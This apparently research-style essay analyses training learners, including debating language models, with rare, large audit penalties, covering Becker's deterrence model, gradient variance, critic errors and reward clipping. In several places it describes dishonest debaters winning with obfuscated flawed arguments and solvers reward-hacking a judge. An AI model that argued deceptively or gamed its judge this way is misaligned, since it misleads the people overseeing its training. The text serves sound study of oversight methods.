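# Training reinforcement learners against rare, very large penalties

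## Why would anyone train with rare, very large penalties?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. A scoring rule rates what the program does, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers have used it to teach programs to play video games, and it is now a standard step in making language models. The method needs a score for everything the program does, but some work takes a lot of effort to score reliably. An expert may need days to check one long technical argument, for example. A trainer can instead check a small random sample of outputs and give a very large penalty for every fault found, hoping that the size of the penalty makes up for its rarity.

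Economists have had an argument for rare, very large penalties since 1968, but it concerns people deciding whether to break the law. A program under training does not decide anything in that sense. Where the two cases might differ depends on how such a program changes in response to reward.

### How a policy learns from reward

The *policy* is the learner's rule for choosing actions. It gives a probability to every action available in a given situation. For a language model, the actions are tokens, the words and word fragments of its text. An *episode* is one complete run of the task, and the *reward* is the number that scores it. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual episode for language models: the model receives a prompt, writes one completion, and gets a single reward for the whole text. A debate is a longer episode, with several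 turns before any reward.

Training aims to raise the expected reward J. If p(τ) is the probability that the policy produces an episode τ, meaning one text it might write, and R(τ) is the reward for that episode, then J is the sum of p(τ)R(τ) over all possible episodes. The trainer wants the gradient of J, which is the direction to move the policy's parameters θ so that J rises fastest. Nobody can add up all possible texts, but the identity ∇p = p ∇ log p turns the gradient into an average of R(τ) ∇ log p(τ) over episodes the policy produces, which the trainer can estimate from a sample.

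So the trainer draws a batch of episodes and multiplies each reward by ∇ log p(τ), the *score function*, which is the direction that makes that particular episode more likely. The log probability of an episode is a sum over its individual choices, plus terms for the environment that do not depend on θ. That gives the *policy gradient* in the form in which most algorithms use it:

∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ Aₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

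Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gives to action aₜ in situation sₜ, E is the average over episodes, and Aₜ is the *advantage*, which measures how much better or worse things went than the trainer expected. To compute it, the trainer subtracts an expected value, called the *baseline*, from the actual reward. If all rewards lie between 5 and 6 and there is no baseline, every sampled action gets pushed up, and the better ones only get pushed slightly harder. With a baseline of 5.5, the better actions get pushed up and the worse ones down. This reduces the noise in the gradient. The average gradient stays the same because the probabilities of all actions must add up to one, so an equal push on all of them cancels out.

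Common algorithms add details to this formula. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) takes several steps on each batch, limits how far the batch can change the policy, and estimates the baseline with a second neural network. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) doesn't use that second network. Instead, the trainer samples several answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) reproduces this formula. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) classes both PPO and GRPO as policy-gradient methods that estimate the advantage differently.

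### Becker's argument

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, asked how much a society should spend on catching offenders and how hard it should punish the ones it catches. He assumed that people offend when they expect to get more out of it than out of using their time in some other way. Someone who gains Y from an offence, and who faces a probability p of conviction and a fine f, has the expected utility

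p · U(Y − f) + (1 − p) · U(Y)

where U measures how much the person values an amount of money. A risk-neutral person values money in strict proportion, so the expression shrinks to Y − pf. The probability and the fine now matter only through their product, the *expected fine*. One chance in two of paying $4 deters exactly as much as one chance in a hundred of paying $200.

Catching people costs money, however. Becker added up society's loss from three sources: the harm that offences do, the cost of catching and convicting offenders, and the cost of punishing them. If the probability of conviction, p, is halved and the punishment, f, is doubled, a risk-neutral population commits just as many offences as before. The harm and the cost of punishment stay the same, but the cost of police and courts falls. The same reasoning applies to further cuts in p, so for risk-neutral offenders the loss is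 smallest when p is arbitrarily close to zero and f is high enough to keep pf at its optimal level. Becker suggested that this might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries caught few criminals and punished them severely.

Becker did not think it fitted actual criminals very well. Judges had long believed that certainty of detection deters more than severity of punishment, and the American felony data of his day suggested the same. In his framework, this means that offenders on balance like risk, so rare, severe punishment deters them less than the average punishment per offence would suggest (the opposite would hold for people who dislike risk). He also noted that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very harsh.

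Very large penalties are easier to impose on a program than on a person. A court cannot collect more than an offender owns, prisons are expensive to run, and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment seems too harsh. A program's penalty is a negative reward, and a developer can set a penalty of 200 as easily as one of 4.

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, carried Becker's model over to language models with few changes. In their basic model a solver produces answers and an auditor inspects some of them. The solver has a reason to behave well when its "deterrence margin" is positive:

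audit probability × (reward after a clean verdict − reward after a bad one) − gain from misbehaving

This is Becker's comparison of the expected penalty, pf, with the gain from misbehaving, Y. Unlike in Becker's simplest case, their auditor also learns. Heavy penalties make misbehaviour rare, and auditing is then no longer worthwhile for the auditor. A trainer can avoid this problem by fixing the audit probability in advance.

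Agarwal and colleagues call a model incentivized toward a behaviour only when the training signal locally raises the probability of that behaviour. The model doesn't have to reason about fines. This definition is sensible, but it makes the argument depend entirely on the training signal. Becker's offender has some idea of p and f before acting, whereas the policy has access to neither number and changes only through the rewards of episodes it has already produced.

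### Debate and the flaw that nobody can find

Debate is a method for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018. Two systems argue about the answer to a question, a judge (a person or a weaker model) picks the winner, and the result becomes the reward. A judge who could not answer the question alone may still recognise a mistake once one system points it out in the other's argument.

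That depends on the opponent being able to find the mistake, and in an *obfuscated argument* neither debater can. For example, suppose the debate is about whether an enormous number N is prime, and N is really the product of two different primes, both too large for the debaters to find. Fast tests can show that N is not prime without revealing a factor, so the honest debater knows the right answer. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that N has no factor below X and none between X and the square root of N. If both claims were true, N would be prime, since any number that is not prime has a factor no larger than its square root. Exactly one of the claims is false, but a debater who could always tell which one could find the factor by repeating the question with different values of X, and we assumed that neither debater can find it. The honest debater can therefore only insist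 that there is a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest proof.

A judge who knows that factoring is hard would probably see through this example. Debates between people about physics questions have produced harder cases: long arguments in which almost every step is correct and neither side can identify the one that is wrong. Honest arguments can also be long, so length doesn't show that an argument is flawed. If one step in a thousand is wrong, checking a single step at random misses the error 99.9% of the time. Only checking the whole argument is reliable, and debate is meant to avoid that work. Theorists have looked for better rules, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) lists among the results a 2025 protocol that mitigates the problem. Its guarantee holds only under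 certain assumptions about how stable the argument is.

Large penalties look attractive in debate because they don't require either debater to find the flaw in an argument. If full audits of a few debates lead to large enough penalties for the dishonest side, training might discourage flawed arguments of this kind in general.

Laboratories now use debate training too. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class at Google DeepMind to play both sides of a debate about mathematics problems. One player wrote a solution, the other criticised it, and a weaker, fixed model acted as judge, voting eight times on whether the solution was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest. When the researchers left the critic out, the solver learned to fool the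 judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With the critic, accuracy on held-out problems peaked at about 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without it, and stayed near its peak. In early runs the critic won almost every debate by writing at great length, so the researchers limited its critiques to 150 words or fewer.

Kenton and colleagues used an answer key to measure accuracy but not to set the debate rewards. Most tasks that people would want to use debate for have no answer key. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that people cannot judge work quickly enough during training when a single attempt may run to millions of tokens. They would have a model do the judging, while people design the debate rules and audit the results. Experiments by Carro and colleagues give some reason to keep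 people involved. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, but in most settings it did not produce a comparable gain for weaker language models.

The trainer then has many rewards from a fallible judge and only a few audits by reliable people. Multiplying the penalties from those audits by a large number is an obvious thing to try.

### Two schemes with the same expected fine

In a small example, a debater can write an honest argument, which earns 0 from the judge, or a flawed but more persuasive one, which earns 1. The trainer audits debates at random and fines the debater for any flaw. Under the *severe scheme*, the trainer audits one debate in a hundred and the fine is 200. Under the *mild scheme*, the trainer audits half of them and the fine is 4.

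| | Severe scheme | Mild scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Audit probability | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Fine for a flaw | 200 | 4 |
| Expected fine | 2 | 2 |
| Flawed argument, no audit | 1 | 1 |
| Flawed argument, audit | −199 | −3 |
| Flawed argument, on average | −1 | −1 |
| Audits per 1,000 debates | 10 | 500 |

Under both schemes, a flawed argument loses 1 on average and the deterrence margin of Agarwal and colleagues is +1, but the severe scheme needs one-fiftieth as many audits.

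The example assumes that an audit always finds the flaw and never fines an honest argument. The first assumption is optimistic for obfuscated arguments. If audits caught only a fraction d of the flaws, the expected fine would drop from 2 to 2d, and the learner would gain on average from making flawed arguments whenever d was below one half. This would happen under both schemes, so the assumption does not bias the comparison of averages.

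Becker's argument appears to hold for policy gradients. Let q be the probability that the policy writes a flawed argument, and let one parameter θ control it through the logistic curve q = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Under both schemes, the expected reward is −q and its gradient with respect to θ is −q(1 − q). A policy that writes flawed arguments a fifth of the time gets a gradient of −0.16, whether the fine is 4 or 200. With exact gradients, the two schemes would therefore train identical policies, and the trainer should choose the cheaper one. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested that kind of equality experimentally in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*.

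Real training estimates the gradient from a finite batch of debates, and the algorithm usually rescales or limits the signal from that batch before updating the policy. Does a learner trained this way still respond to the expected fine?

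## How often does the learner meet the penalty, and how noisy is the lesson?

On average it does, but each update comes from one batch of debates, and under the severe scheme most batches contain few or no fines. The two schemes therefore differ even before any normalization or clipping.

### Batches without a fine

If the trainer audits each flawed argument with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that N flawed arguments all escape is

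(1 − p)^N

Under the severe scheme, the chance that the learner has never been penalized is 37% after 100 flawed arguments and 5% after 300. Under the mild scheme, it is below one in a thousand after ten.

Batches also contain honest arguments, which makes fines rarer. Suppose that 10% of a debater's arguments are flawed, that 1% of flawed arguments are fined, and that the trainer samples 512 debates. Each debate then has a 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 chance of producing a fine, so about 60% of batches contain no fine (0.999^512 ≈ 0.60). In those batches, every flawed argument earns 1 and every honest one earns 0, so the update makes flawed arguments more likely.

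In the one-parameter example, the exact gradient at q = 0.1 is −0.09. A typical batch without a fine gives an estimate of +0.09, which is the right size but has the wrong sign. A batch with one fine gives about −0.26, and a batch with two gives about −0.61. The estimates average −0.09 over all batches, but hardly any single batch comes close to that value.

GRPO compares answers within a small group, which creates a further problem. If all rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculated how often a group produces an update while missing some rare kind of correct answer. The same counting works for fines. A group of N arguments mixes honest and flawed ones, but contains no fine, with probability

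(1 − qp)^N − (1 − q)^N − (q(1 − p))^N

The first term counts groups without a fine. The other two remove the groups in which all arguments are honest or all are flawed. With q at 10%, the chance of such a misleading group is:

| Arguments in the group | Severe scheme | Mild scheme |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 56% | 23% |
| 32 | 93% | 16% |
| 128 | 88% | 0.1% |
| 512 | 60% | practically 0 |
| 2,048 | 13% | practically 0 |

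Under the severe scheme, increasing the group size from 8 arguments to 32 makes things worse, because almost every group now contains a flaw and very few contain a fine. Plyusov and colleagues found a similar pattern with rare correct answers. On a set of competition mathematics problems, a language model trained with groups of 8 did better on single attempts than one trained with groups of 2, but it solved fewer problems when allowed 256 attempts, apparently because rare solutions had become less likely. Training with groups of 32 largely fixed this.

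### The variance at a fixed expected fine

Now hold the expected fine at c and vary only the audit probability. The fine must then be c/p. A flawed argument pays c/p with probability p and nothing otherwise, so the mean of the squared payment is p(c/p)² = c²/p. Subtracting the square of the mean gives the variance:

c²/p − c² = c²(1 − p)/p

In the example, c is 2. The average loss from a flawed argument is 1 under both schemes, but the standard deviation is 19.9 under the severe scheme and 2.0 under the mild one. For the average loss to be two standard errors from zero, the trainer needs a number of flawed arguments equal to four times the variance, which is about 1,600 under the severe scheme and 16 under the mild one.

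Engineers face the same problem when they test safety-critical systems. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, give the sample size needed to estimate a failure probability by plain sampling, which is about 10¹¹ runs for an error below 10% if the failure happens once in a billion runs. In a small grid world, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, needed about 19,300 episodes before their estimate of a 0.4% event settled. Their policy stayed fixed, whereas a policy in training changes after every batch, so old samples gradually stop describing it.

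Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, applied the same reasoning to training a driving policy that earns between −1 and 1 on an ordinary trip and −r after an accident. To keep the probability of accidents below p, the penalty r has to be much larger than 1/p. Otherwise a reckless policy that completes more overtaking manoeuvres can still score better on average. The variance of the reward is then about pr², which is also much larger than 1/p, and the learner needs 1/p trips on average to see an accident. They concluded that safety should not be enforced through the reward, and instead put hard constraints into a trajectory planner that does no learning. Unlike with accidents, a trainer can choose to make audits more frequent.

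### The signal fades as the flaw becomes rare

The sample sizes above count flawed arguments, and successful training produces fewer and fewer of those. The theory of *bandits*, problems in which each episode is a single choice, shows what happens to the gradient. For two actions whose average rewards differ by Δ, *Small steps no more* (2025) gives the expected change in the worse action's parameter after one update as

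−η · π(1 − π) · Δ

where π is the probability of that action and η is the *learning rate*, which sets the size of the steps. The action's own probability multiplies the push against it. This is because the policy gradient averages over episodes that the policy itself produces, and a behaviour found in one episode out of a thousand supplies only a thousandth of them. In the debate example the gradient is −0.16 when a fifth of arguments are flawed, about −0.01 when 1% are, and about −0.001 when 0.1% are.

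Progress therefore slows even with exact gradients. When q is small, 1/q grows by roughly the same amount with each update, so going from 1% to 0.1% takes ten times as many updates as going from 10% to 1%. More generally, Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023) proved in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* that after t updates, no action's probability has fallen faster than in proportion to 1/t.

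This slowdown affects both schemes equally, but under the severe one fines also become rare. When 1% of arguments are flawed, about one in twenty batches of 512 debates contains a fine. At 0.1%, about one in two hundred does. The flawed arguments between fines go unpunished and push q back up, though only weakly, because their effect also shrinks as q falls. Collecting 1,600 flawed arguments takes 16,000 debates at a flaw rate of 10% and 160,000 at 1%.

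### Why a correct average can still train badly

The policy-gradient estimate is *unbiased* (right on average) under both schemes. But each update changes the policy that produces the next batch, so the order in which the penalties arrive matters.

Suppose the trainer updates the one-parameter policy after every debate with a learning rate of 0.05, and 10% of its arguments are flawed at the start. If the first flawed argument draws the fine of 200, the probability of a flaw drops to about one in 70,000. There is a 37% chance that the first 100 flawed arguments all escape the fine. In that case, the probability of a flaw rises to about 68%, and a fine on the next flawed argument only brings it back to about 8%. The later fine changes the parameter less because the update is also multiplied by 1 − q, which shrinks as flaws become common. Under the mild scheme, a fine on the first flawed argument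 lowers the probability from 10% to 8.8%, and a run of 100 escapes practically never happens.

The example's single parameter controls only the flaw, so the first of these outcomes may make a severe penalty look better than it would be in a neural network. There, the same parameters produce everything the model writes, so a step 199 times the usual size can damage abilities unrelated to the flaw.

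A trainer can protect the policy with a smaller learning rate, η. In a standard bound that Mei and colleagues start from, expected progress per update grows with η, while the allowance for noise grows with η² and with the square of R, the size of the largest possible reward or penalty. Part of their refined proof requires η to be below 2/(9R). That limit is about 0.001 for the severe scheme, with R = 199, and about 0.07 for the mild scheme, with R = 3. These are conditions for a proof, and training may well work outside them, but they give some idea of how much more slowly the severe scheme may have to train.

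*Small steps no more* shows that the limit isn't strictly necessary. As long as rewards are bounded and no two actions have the same average reward, the plain algorithm converges to the best action with probability one, at any constant learning rate. A fine of 200 is bounded, so the debater in the example would eventually become honest. This counts in favour of rare penalties, but the guarantee holds only as the number of updates goes to infinity. It also doesn't cover natural and normalized policy gradients, two variants that learn faster when gradients are exact but can get stuck on an inferior action forever when they learn from samples.

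Variance alone doesn't determine the result either. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) compared baselines that gave the gradient the same variance, and some runs still ended on a worse policy. A low baseline made the learner repeat whatever it had just tried, because almost any reward was then above the baseline. In the debate example, the learner can come to repeat flawed arguments in the same way when they escape an audit.

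The example also leaves out ordinary noise. Real judges are inconsistent and some questions are harder than others, so the episodes without a fine also add variation. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, analysed the case in which only a fraction ρ of the data contributes to the expected gradient. If the rest is equally noisy, an estimate that uses all the data has at least 1/ρ times the variance of one that keeps only the informative part. They expected the extra variance to mislead training.

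### Experiments with rare, large costs

Paul, Osborne and Whiteson (2018), in *Fingerprint Policy Optimisation for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, ran an experiment similar to a rare audit. They trained a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", to walk, and gave it a 5% chance of damage whenever it exceeded a speed limit. Damage brought a large negative reward and ended the episode. Ordinary training with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a forerunner of PPO, went well until about 750 iterations, when the ant became fast enough to risk damage and its expected return fell. The final policies broke the speed limit about half the time, with a median expected return of −1,669 over ten runs.

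One comparison isolates the effect of sampling. The researchers computed the gradient separately with and without damage and weighted the two by their true probabilities, instead of waiting for damage to occur by chance. This left the average gradient unchanged but included the rare cost in every update. The median return rose to 273. (The researchers' own method, which chooses how often damage happens during training, reached 674.) Since the expected cost was the same, the ordinary learner failed mainly because it encountered the cost only when damage happened by chance.

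In a simpler task, the same researchers had a learner walk towards a cliff whose position varied, with a penalty of 5,000 for falling off. Under ordinary training, the middle half of runs ended with expected returns between −1,479 and 243. Without the penalty, ordinary training was far more stable.

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues used PPO to train simulated cars to make a self-driving car crash. The reward was 20 for a crash and 0 otherwise. Training on all the data made no progress from the start, but PPO learned the task after the researchers dropped the 99.3% of steps in which no crash was near. The rare event was rewarded, not penalized, so the experiment supports the argument about variance but doesn't test whether a rare penalty deters a learner.

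### What larger batches buy

This noise averages out over enough debates, because the variance of a batch average is inversely proportional to the batch size. Many small steps average the noise in much the same way as one large batch. But to match the precision of the mild scheme with 512 debates, the severe scheme needs 99 times as many, or about 50,700.

The mild scheme audits about 256 of its 512 debates, and the severe scheme audits about 507 of its 50,700. With n flawed arguments, the average fine per flawed argument has variance c²(1 − p)/(pn), and the scheme audits about pn of those arguments. Multiplying the two gives c²(1 − p), which barely depends on p when audits are rare. The precision of this average therefore depends mostly on the number of audits. The severe scheme audits a smaller share of its debates, but for an equally precise estimate it needs about twice as many audits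 as the mild scheme and about 100 times as many debates.

The severe scheme still has an advantage if the trainer needs many debates anyway. In a run of a million debates with 10% of arguments flawed, it produces about 1,000 fines from 10,000 audits, which is plenty to learn from. The mild scheme would need 500,000 audits for the same run. But if only 0.1% of arguments are flawed, the severe scheme produces only about ten fines in a million debates.

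Longer debates don't increase the number of audits in a batch. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018) points out that the number of independent samples in a batch is the number of complete episodes, which can be far smaller than the number of actions. A batch of 512 debates may contain millions of tokens, but the severe scheme audits only about five of the debates.

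## What does a very large penalty do to reward scales and value estimates?

A batch that does contain a fine brings a reward of −199 into training that otherwise handles only zeros and ones. In PPO this reward affects the policy directly and also through the *critic*, the second neural network, which supplies the baseline. The critic receives a debate up to some point s and predicts V(s), the average final reward of debates that continue from there. In the simplest version, the advantage is

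A = R − V(s)

where R is the reward the debate actually earned. The trainer usually fits the critic by minimizing the squared error (R − V(s))². The prediction that minimizes it is the average reward, which is what a baseline should be. But squaring also makes one extreme reward count for more than hundreds of ordinary ones.

### One fine in a squared-error loss

Suppose a batch of 512 debates has 461 honest arguments and 51 flawed ones, one of which incurs the fine of 200. The critic correctly predicts −0.1 at the start of every debate. The squared error is about 39,600 for the fined debate and about 65 for the other 511 combined.

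If the critic had to make the same prediction for all debates, refitting it to this batch would only move that prediction from −0.1 to −0.29. But a critic's predictions can depend on a debate's content, so the fine may be averaged over a much smaller group. Suppose 20 of the debates share a topic, of which 18 are honest, one is flawed but unaudited, and one is fined. Their average reward is −9.9. If the critic fits them closely, the next honest argument on that topic gets an advantage of +9.9 instead of +0.1, and the next flawed argument that escapes an audit gets +10.9 instead of +1.1. The update strongly reinforces both. As with any baseline, the error cancels out on average, but it adds noise. After a long run without fines, the error has the opposite sign, because the critic then predicts about +0.1 and honest arguments get a slightly negative advantage.

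van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, isolated the effect of rare outliers on a small network. It had to convert binary numbers between 0 and 1,023 into ordinary ones, but every thousandth example had the answer 65,535. Plain gradient descent worked best with a very small learning rate, which limited the damage from the outliers, and between them the network hardly improved. Part of the reason is that errors grow in proportion to the targets and so do the weights of the last layer. The updates to the earlier layers multiply the two, so doubling the targets quadruples these updates.

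Large rewards cause similar trouble in language models. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, used PPO to train a small model on the unbounded scores of a reward model, a network that imitates human ratings. They argue that large rewards make the critic's task harder, which destabilizes the advantages and then the policy. After one pass through the data, the model won only 0.1% of length-corrected comparisons with its starting version on one benchmark. With rewards squeezed between 0 and 1, it won 70.8%. The benefit was smaller under GRPO, which has no critic, and this supports their explanation. But the model trained on unbounded scores had also learned to exploit errors in the reward model, so instability was probably not the only cause of its poor result.

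Critic errors do more harm when the trainer uses the critic's predictions in place of actual rewards. In *generalized advantage estimation*, a setting λ controls how much the advantage relies on the critic's later predictions. At λ = 1, the advantage is given by the formula above, and a wrong prediction only adds noise. Below 1, wrong predictions also shift the average advantage. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, trained a language model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve, with rewards of 0 or 1. Training was stable at λ = 1 but not at 0.99, where the critic predicted values outside the possible range. Forcing the critic's output into that range fixed the problem.

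The same repair would help less under the severe scheme. Its rewards run from −199 to 1, so a bound wide enough to include the penalty would rule out very few mistakes. The true averages for honest and flawed arguments, 0 and −1, both lie in the top 1% of that range.

### The noise that a perfect critic leaves

Now suppose the critic is perfect and can recognise flawed arguments, so it predicts −1 for each of them under either scheme. Under the severe scheme, a flawed argument earns 1 if it escapes the audit, which is 2 more than predicted, and −199 if the trainer audits it, which is 198 less. The advantage is therefore +2 in 99% of cases and −198 in 1%. Its mean is zero and its standard deviation is 19.9, the same as that of the fine itself. Under the mild scheme, the two advantages are +2 and −2.

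No baseline can predict the audit draw, because the trainer makes it independently of the debate. The trainer could give the result of the draw to the critic but not to the policy, much as Qi and colleagues give the critic the reference answer. The critic can legitimately use the draw because it doesn't depend on what the debater writes. If 10% of arguments are flawed, the critic would predict −19.9 for audited debates and 0.1 for the rest. A fined argument would still earn 179.1 less than predicted, and in the one-parameter example, the variance of the gradient would fall by only about a fifth.

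Relying on the critic's predictions could in principle work better. At λ = 0, the advantage of the step that introduces the flaw is the change in the critic's prediction at that step, from −0.1 to −1, regardless of the audit draw. But the critic would have to detect the flaw as the debater writes it and learn the expected penalty from only a few fines, which is a strong assumption for obfuscated arguments.

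### Clipping and compressing the reward

The oldest fix is to remove extreme rewards before any network receives them. DQN, a program DeepMind published in 2015, learned to play many Atari games with one set of training settings. Its developers *clipped* every reward to the range from −1 to 1 because the games' scores differ so much in size. Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018) point out in *Observe and Look Further* that a bowling program trained this way gets the same reward for knocking down one pin as for all ten.

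Clipping reduces the fine from 200 to 1. The expected fine drops from 2 to 0.01, so a flawed argument now earns 0.99 on average. Clipping also weakens the mild scheme, where the fine drops from 4 to 1 and a flawed argument earns 0.5 on average.

Gentler methods reduce extreme rewards without cutting them off. Fu and colleagues subtract the reward of a reference answer and apply the logistic curve, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The *symlog* function keeps the sign of x and replaces its size with ln(|x| + 1), so −199 becomes −5.3 and 1 becomes 0.69. The table shows the average advantage of a flawed argument over an honest one when each method is applied to the total reward of a debate. The honest argument is the reference answer for the logistic curve.

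| Treatment of the reward | Severe scheme | Mild scheme |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 |
| Division by 200 | −0.005 | −0.005 |
| Clipping to [−1, 1] | +0.98 | 0 |
| Logistic curve | +0.22 | −0.11 |
| Symlog | +0.63 | −0.35 |

Only multiplying all rewards by the same positive number, or adding the same number to all of them, is sure to preserve the ranking of policies by expected reward. The other treatments change the objective, and with all three of them the learner gains from flaws under the severe scheme. In Becker's terms, they replace money with a utility function U that is nearly flat for large losses, so the learner prefers risk, as Becker inferred that actual offenders do.

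Raising the fine doesn't help much. If the total reward is clipped, no fine deters flaws unless the trainer audits more than half of the debates. With the logistic curve, the threshold is about 32%. With symlog, a large enough fine can deter flaws, but it would have to be around 10³⁰ if the trainer audits 1% of debates.

Bounded rewards are common in current language-model training. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a training recipe for reasoning models, keeps rewards between −1 and 1 when training is unstable, because outliers from the reward model can destabilize it further. This makes sense if an extreme score is probably a reward-model error, but software that automatically bounds rewards will also shrink an audit penalty that the trainer deliberately made large.

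### Rescaling only the critic's targets

*PopArt*, which van Hasselt and colleagues introduced to replace clipping, does not change the reward. It keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the critic's targets and trains the critic to predict (target − μ)/σ. Whenever μ and σ change, it also adjusts the last layer's weights so that the predictions in original units stay the same. This changes only the critic's units, so policies keep the same ranking by expected reward.

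In *Ms. Pac-Man*, ghosts are worth far more points than pellets. The clipped program treated eating either one the same, while the program with PopArt learned to hunt ghosts. PopArt did at least as well as clipping in 32 of 57 games. It did worse in some others, where collecting many small rewards is a good strategy. Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019), in *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, multiplied all the rewards in a small task by a constant. An ordinary actor-critic program, which trains a policy and a critic together, soon failed as the constant moved away from 1. With PopArt, it still worked when the constant changed by several orders of magnitude.

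A rare fine is harder to handle because it changes the size of only one reward. Suppose that after a long period without fines, μ is 0.1 and σ is 0.3, and each new target has a weight of 1% in the running averages. When a fine arrives, σ jumps to 19.8 before the critic learns from the fine. The critic's target is then about −10 instead of −660, which prevents a destructive update. But the difference between earning 0 and earning 1 shrinks from 3.3 units to 0.05, so the critic learns little about ordinary debates until σ falls again.

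The Atari game *Asterix* contains a penalty of this kind by accident. Its six-digit score counter returns to zero at a million points, which amounts to a single reward of −1,000,000. In *Return-based Scaling*, Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues (2021) found that PopArt's scale jumped after such events and that the program's performance collapsed repeatedly. Their own method also divides the critic's errors by a single number, but it computes that number from all the data since training began, and training remained stable. The best strategy in *Asterix* is to stop scoring just before the counter resets. Stable training doesn't show that a program has learned to do this, so the result is better evidence that training can survive a rare penalty than that the program learns to avoid it.

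### Predicting on a logarithmic scale

DreamerV3, a Google DeepMind program that learns by imagining the results of its actions, handles over 150 tasks with the same settings. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to predict quantities of very different sizes. In the simpler one, a network predicts the symlog of its target, and the program converts the prediction back to the original scale.

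This leaves the reward unchanged but biases the value estimates when the outcome is random. Under the severe scheme, the average symlog reward of a flawed argument is 0.63, which converts back to +0.88, although the true average is −1, so a critic trained this way values flawed arguments above honest ones. At λ = 1 that only adds noise, but at lower settings the critic's error becomes part of the objective and can reward the step that introduces a flaw. Under the mild scheme, the converted value is −0.41, which at least has the right sign.

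Pohlen and colleagues had found the same limit with a compression similar to a square root, which they used in a program that learns the value of each action and picks the action with the highest value. They proved that compression leaves the best policy unchanged if it only rescales the values or if nothing in the environment is random. Neither condition holds here, because their function does more than rescale and the audit is random. With their function, a flawed argument under the severe scheme would be worth 0.27 and an honest one 0, so the program would choose the flawed argument.

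For noisy targets, DreamerV3 therefore uses a *categorical* critic, which assigns probabilities to a fixed set of values, or bins, that are spaced more widely the further they are from zero. Its prediction is the probability-weighted average of the bins. If it learns that a flawed argument earns a reward of 1 in 99% of cases and a fine of −199 in the other 1%, it predicts the correct average, −1. The size of an update doesn't depend on the size of the bins' values, so one fine no longer overwhelms the loss. But the critic needs many fines to estimate their small probability accurately. If it puts the chance of a fine at 2% instead of 1%, its prediction drops to −3, and if it puts it at zero, the prediction rises to +1.

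If the bins are evenly spaced, the trainer also has to choose the range they cover. Chang, Osa and Harada (2026), in *Learning the Supports for Categorical Critic in Reinforcement Learning*, note that a narrow range cuts off extreme values and a wide one makes the bins coarse. A hundred bins between −199 and 1 would each be 2 wide, twice the gap between the average rewards of honest and flawed arguments. Chang and colleagues had the program learn the range during training. On simulated control tasks, this mostly performed as well as using a fixed range and sometimes better, notably with humanoid robots, but those tasks had no rare audits.

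DreamerV3's developers credited these techniques with part of its success, and an earlier version of their paper, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), reports that removing any of them lowered average performance on 14 tasks. In *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks*, Sullivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) added them to PPO and tested them for over 10,000 GPU hours on Atari games and simulated control tasks. When Atari rewards were clipped, adding all the techniques made little difference to PPO's performance. Without clipping, ordinary PPO did much worse. The techniques recovered most of the loss, but PPO with clipping alone still did slightly better.

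Symlog prediction helped most in the unclipped games, while the categorical critic generally hurt, perhaps because every game had to use the same range of bins. Yet symlog prediction is the technique that gets the value of a flawed argument wrong when audits are rare. Atari scores are a poor guide to training with rare audits. Clipping works well on Atari because an agent that collects rewards often will usually score many points, but the fine is meant to stop a debater from winning often with flawed arguments.

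## How much of the penalty is left after advantages are normalized?

GRPO trains no critic, so a rare fine cannot spoil one. But the trainer divides by the group's standard deviation, and a fine of 200 accounts for nearly all of that. For a group of G answers, the advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

Dividing by the group's standard deviation puts all prompts on one scale, so a single learning rate suits rewards of any size. Unless all the rewards in a group are equal, its advantages then average 0 and their squares average 1. This limits the advantage that a penalty can produce, however large the penalty is.

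### The largest advantage a fine can produce

Take G answers that would all earn the same reward, and fine one of them F. The group mean falls by F/G. The fined answer is then F(G − 1)/G below the mean, and each of the others is F/G above it. The standard deviation is F√(G − 1)/G, so F cancels in the division:

- fined answer: −√(G − 1)
- every other answer: +1/√(G − 1)

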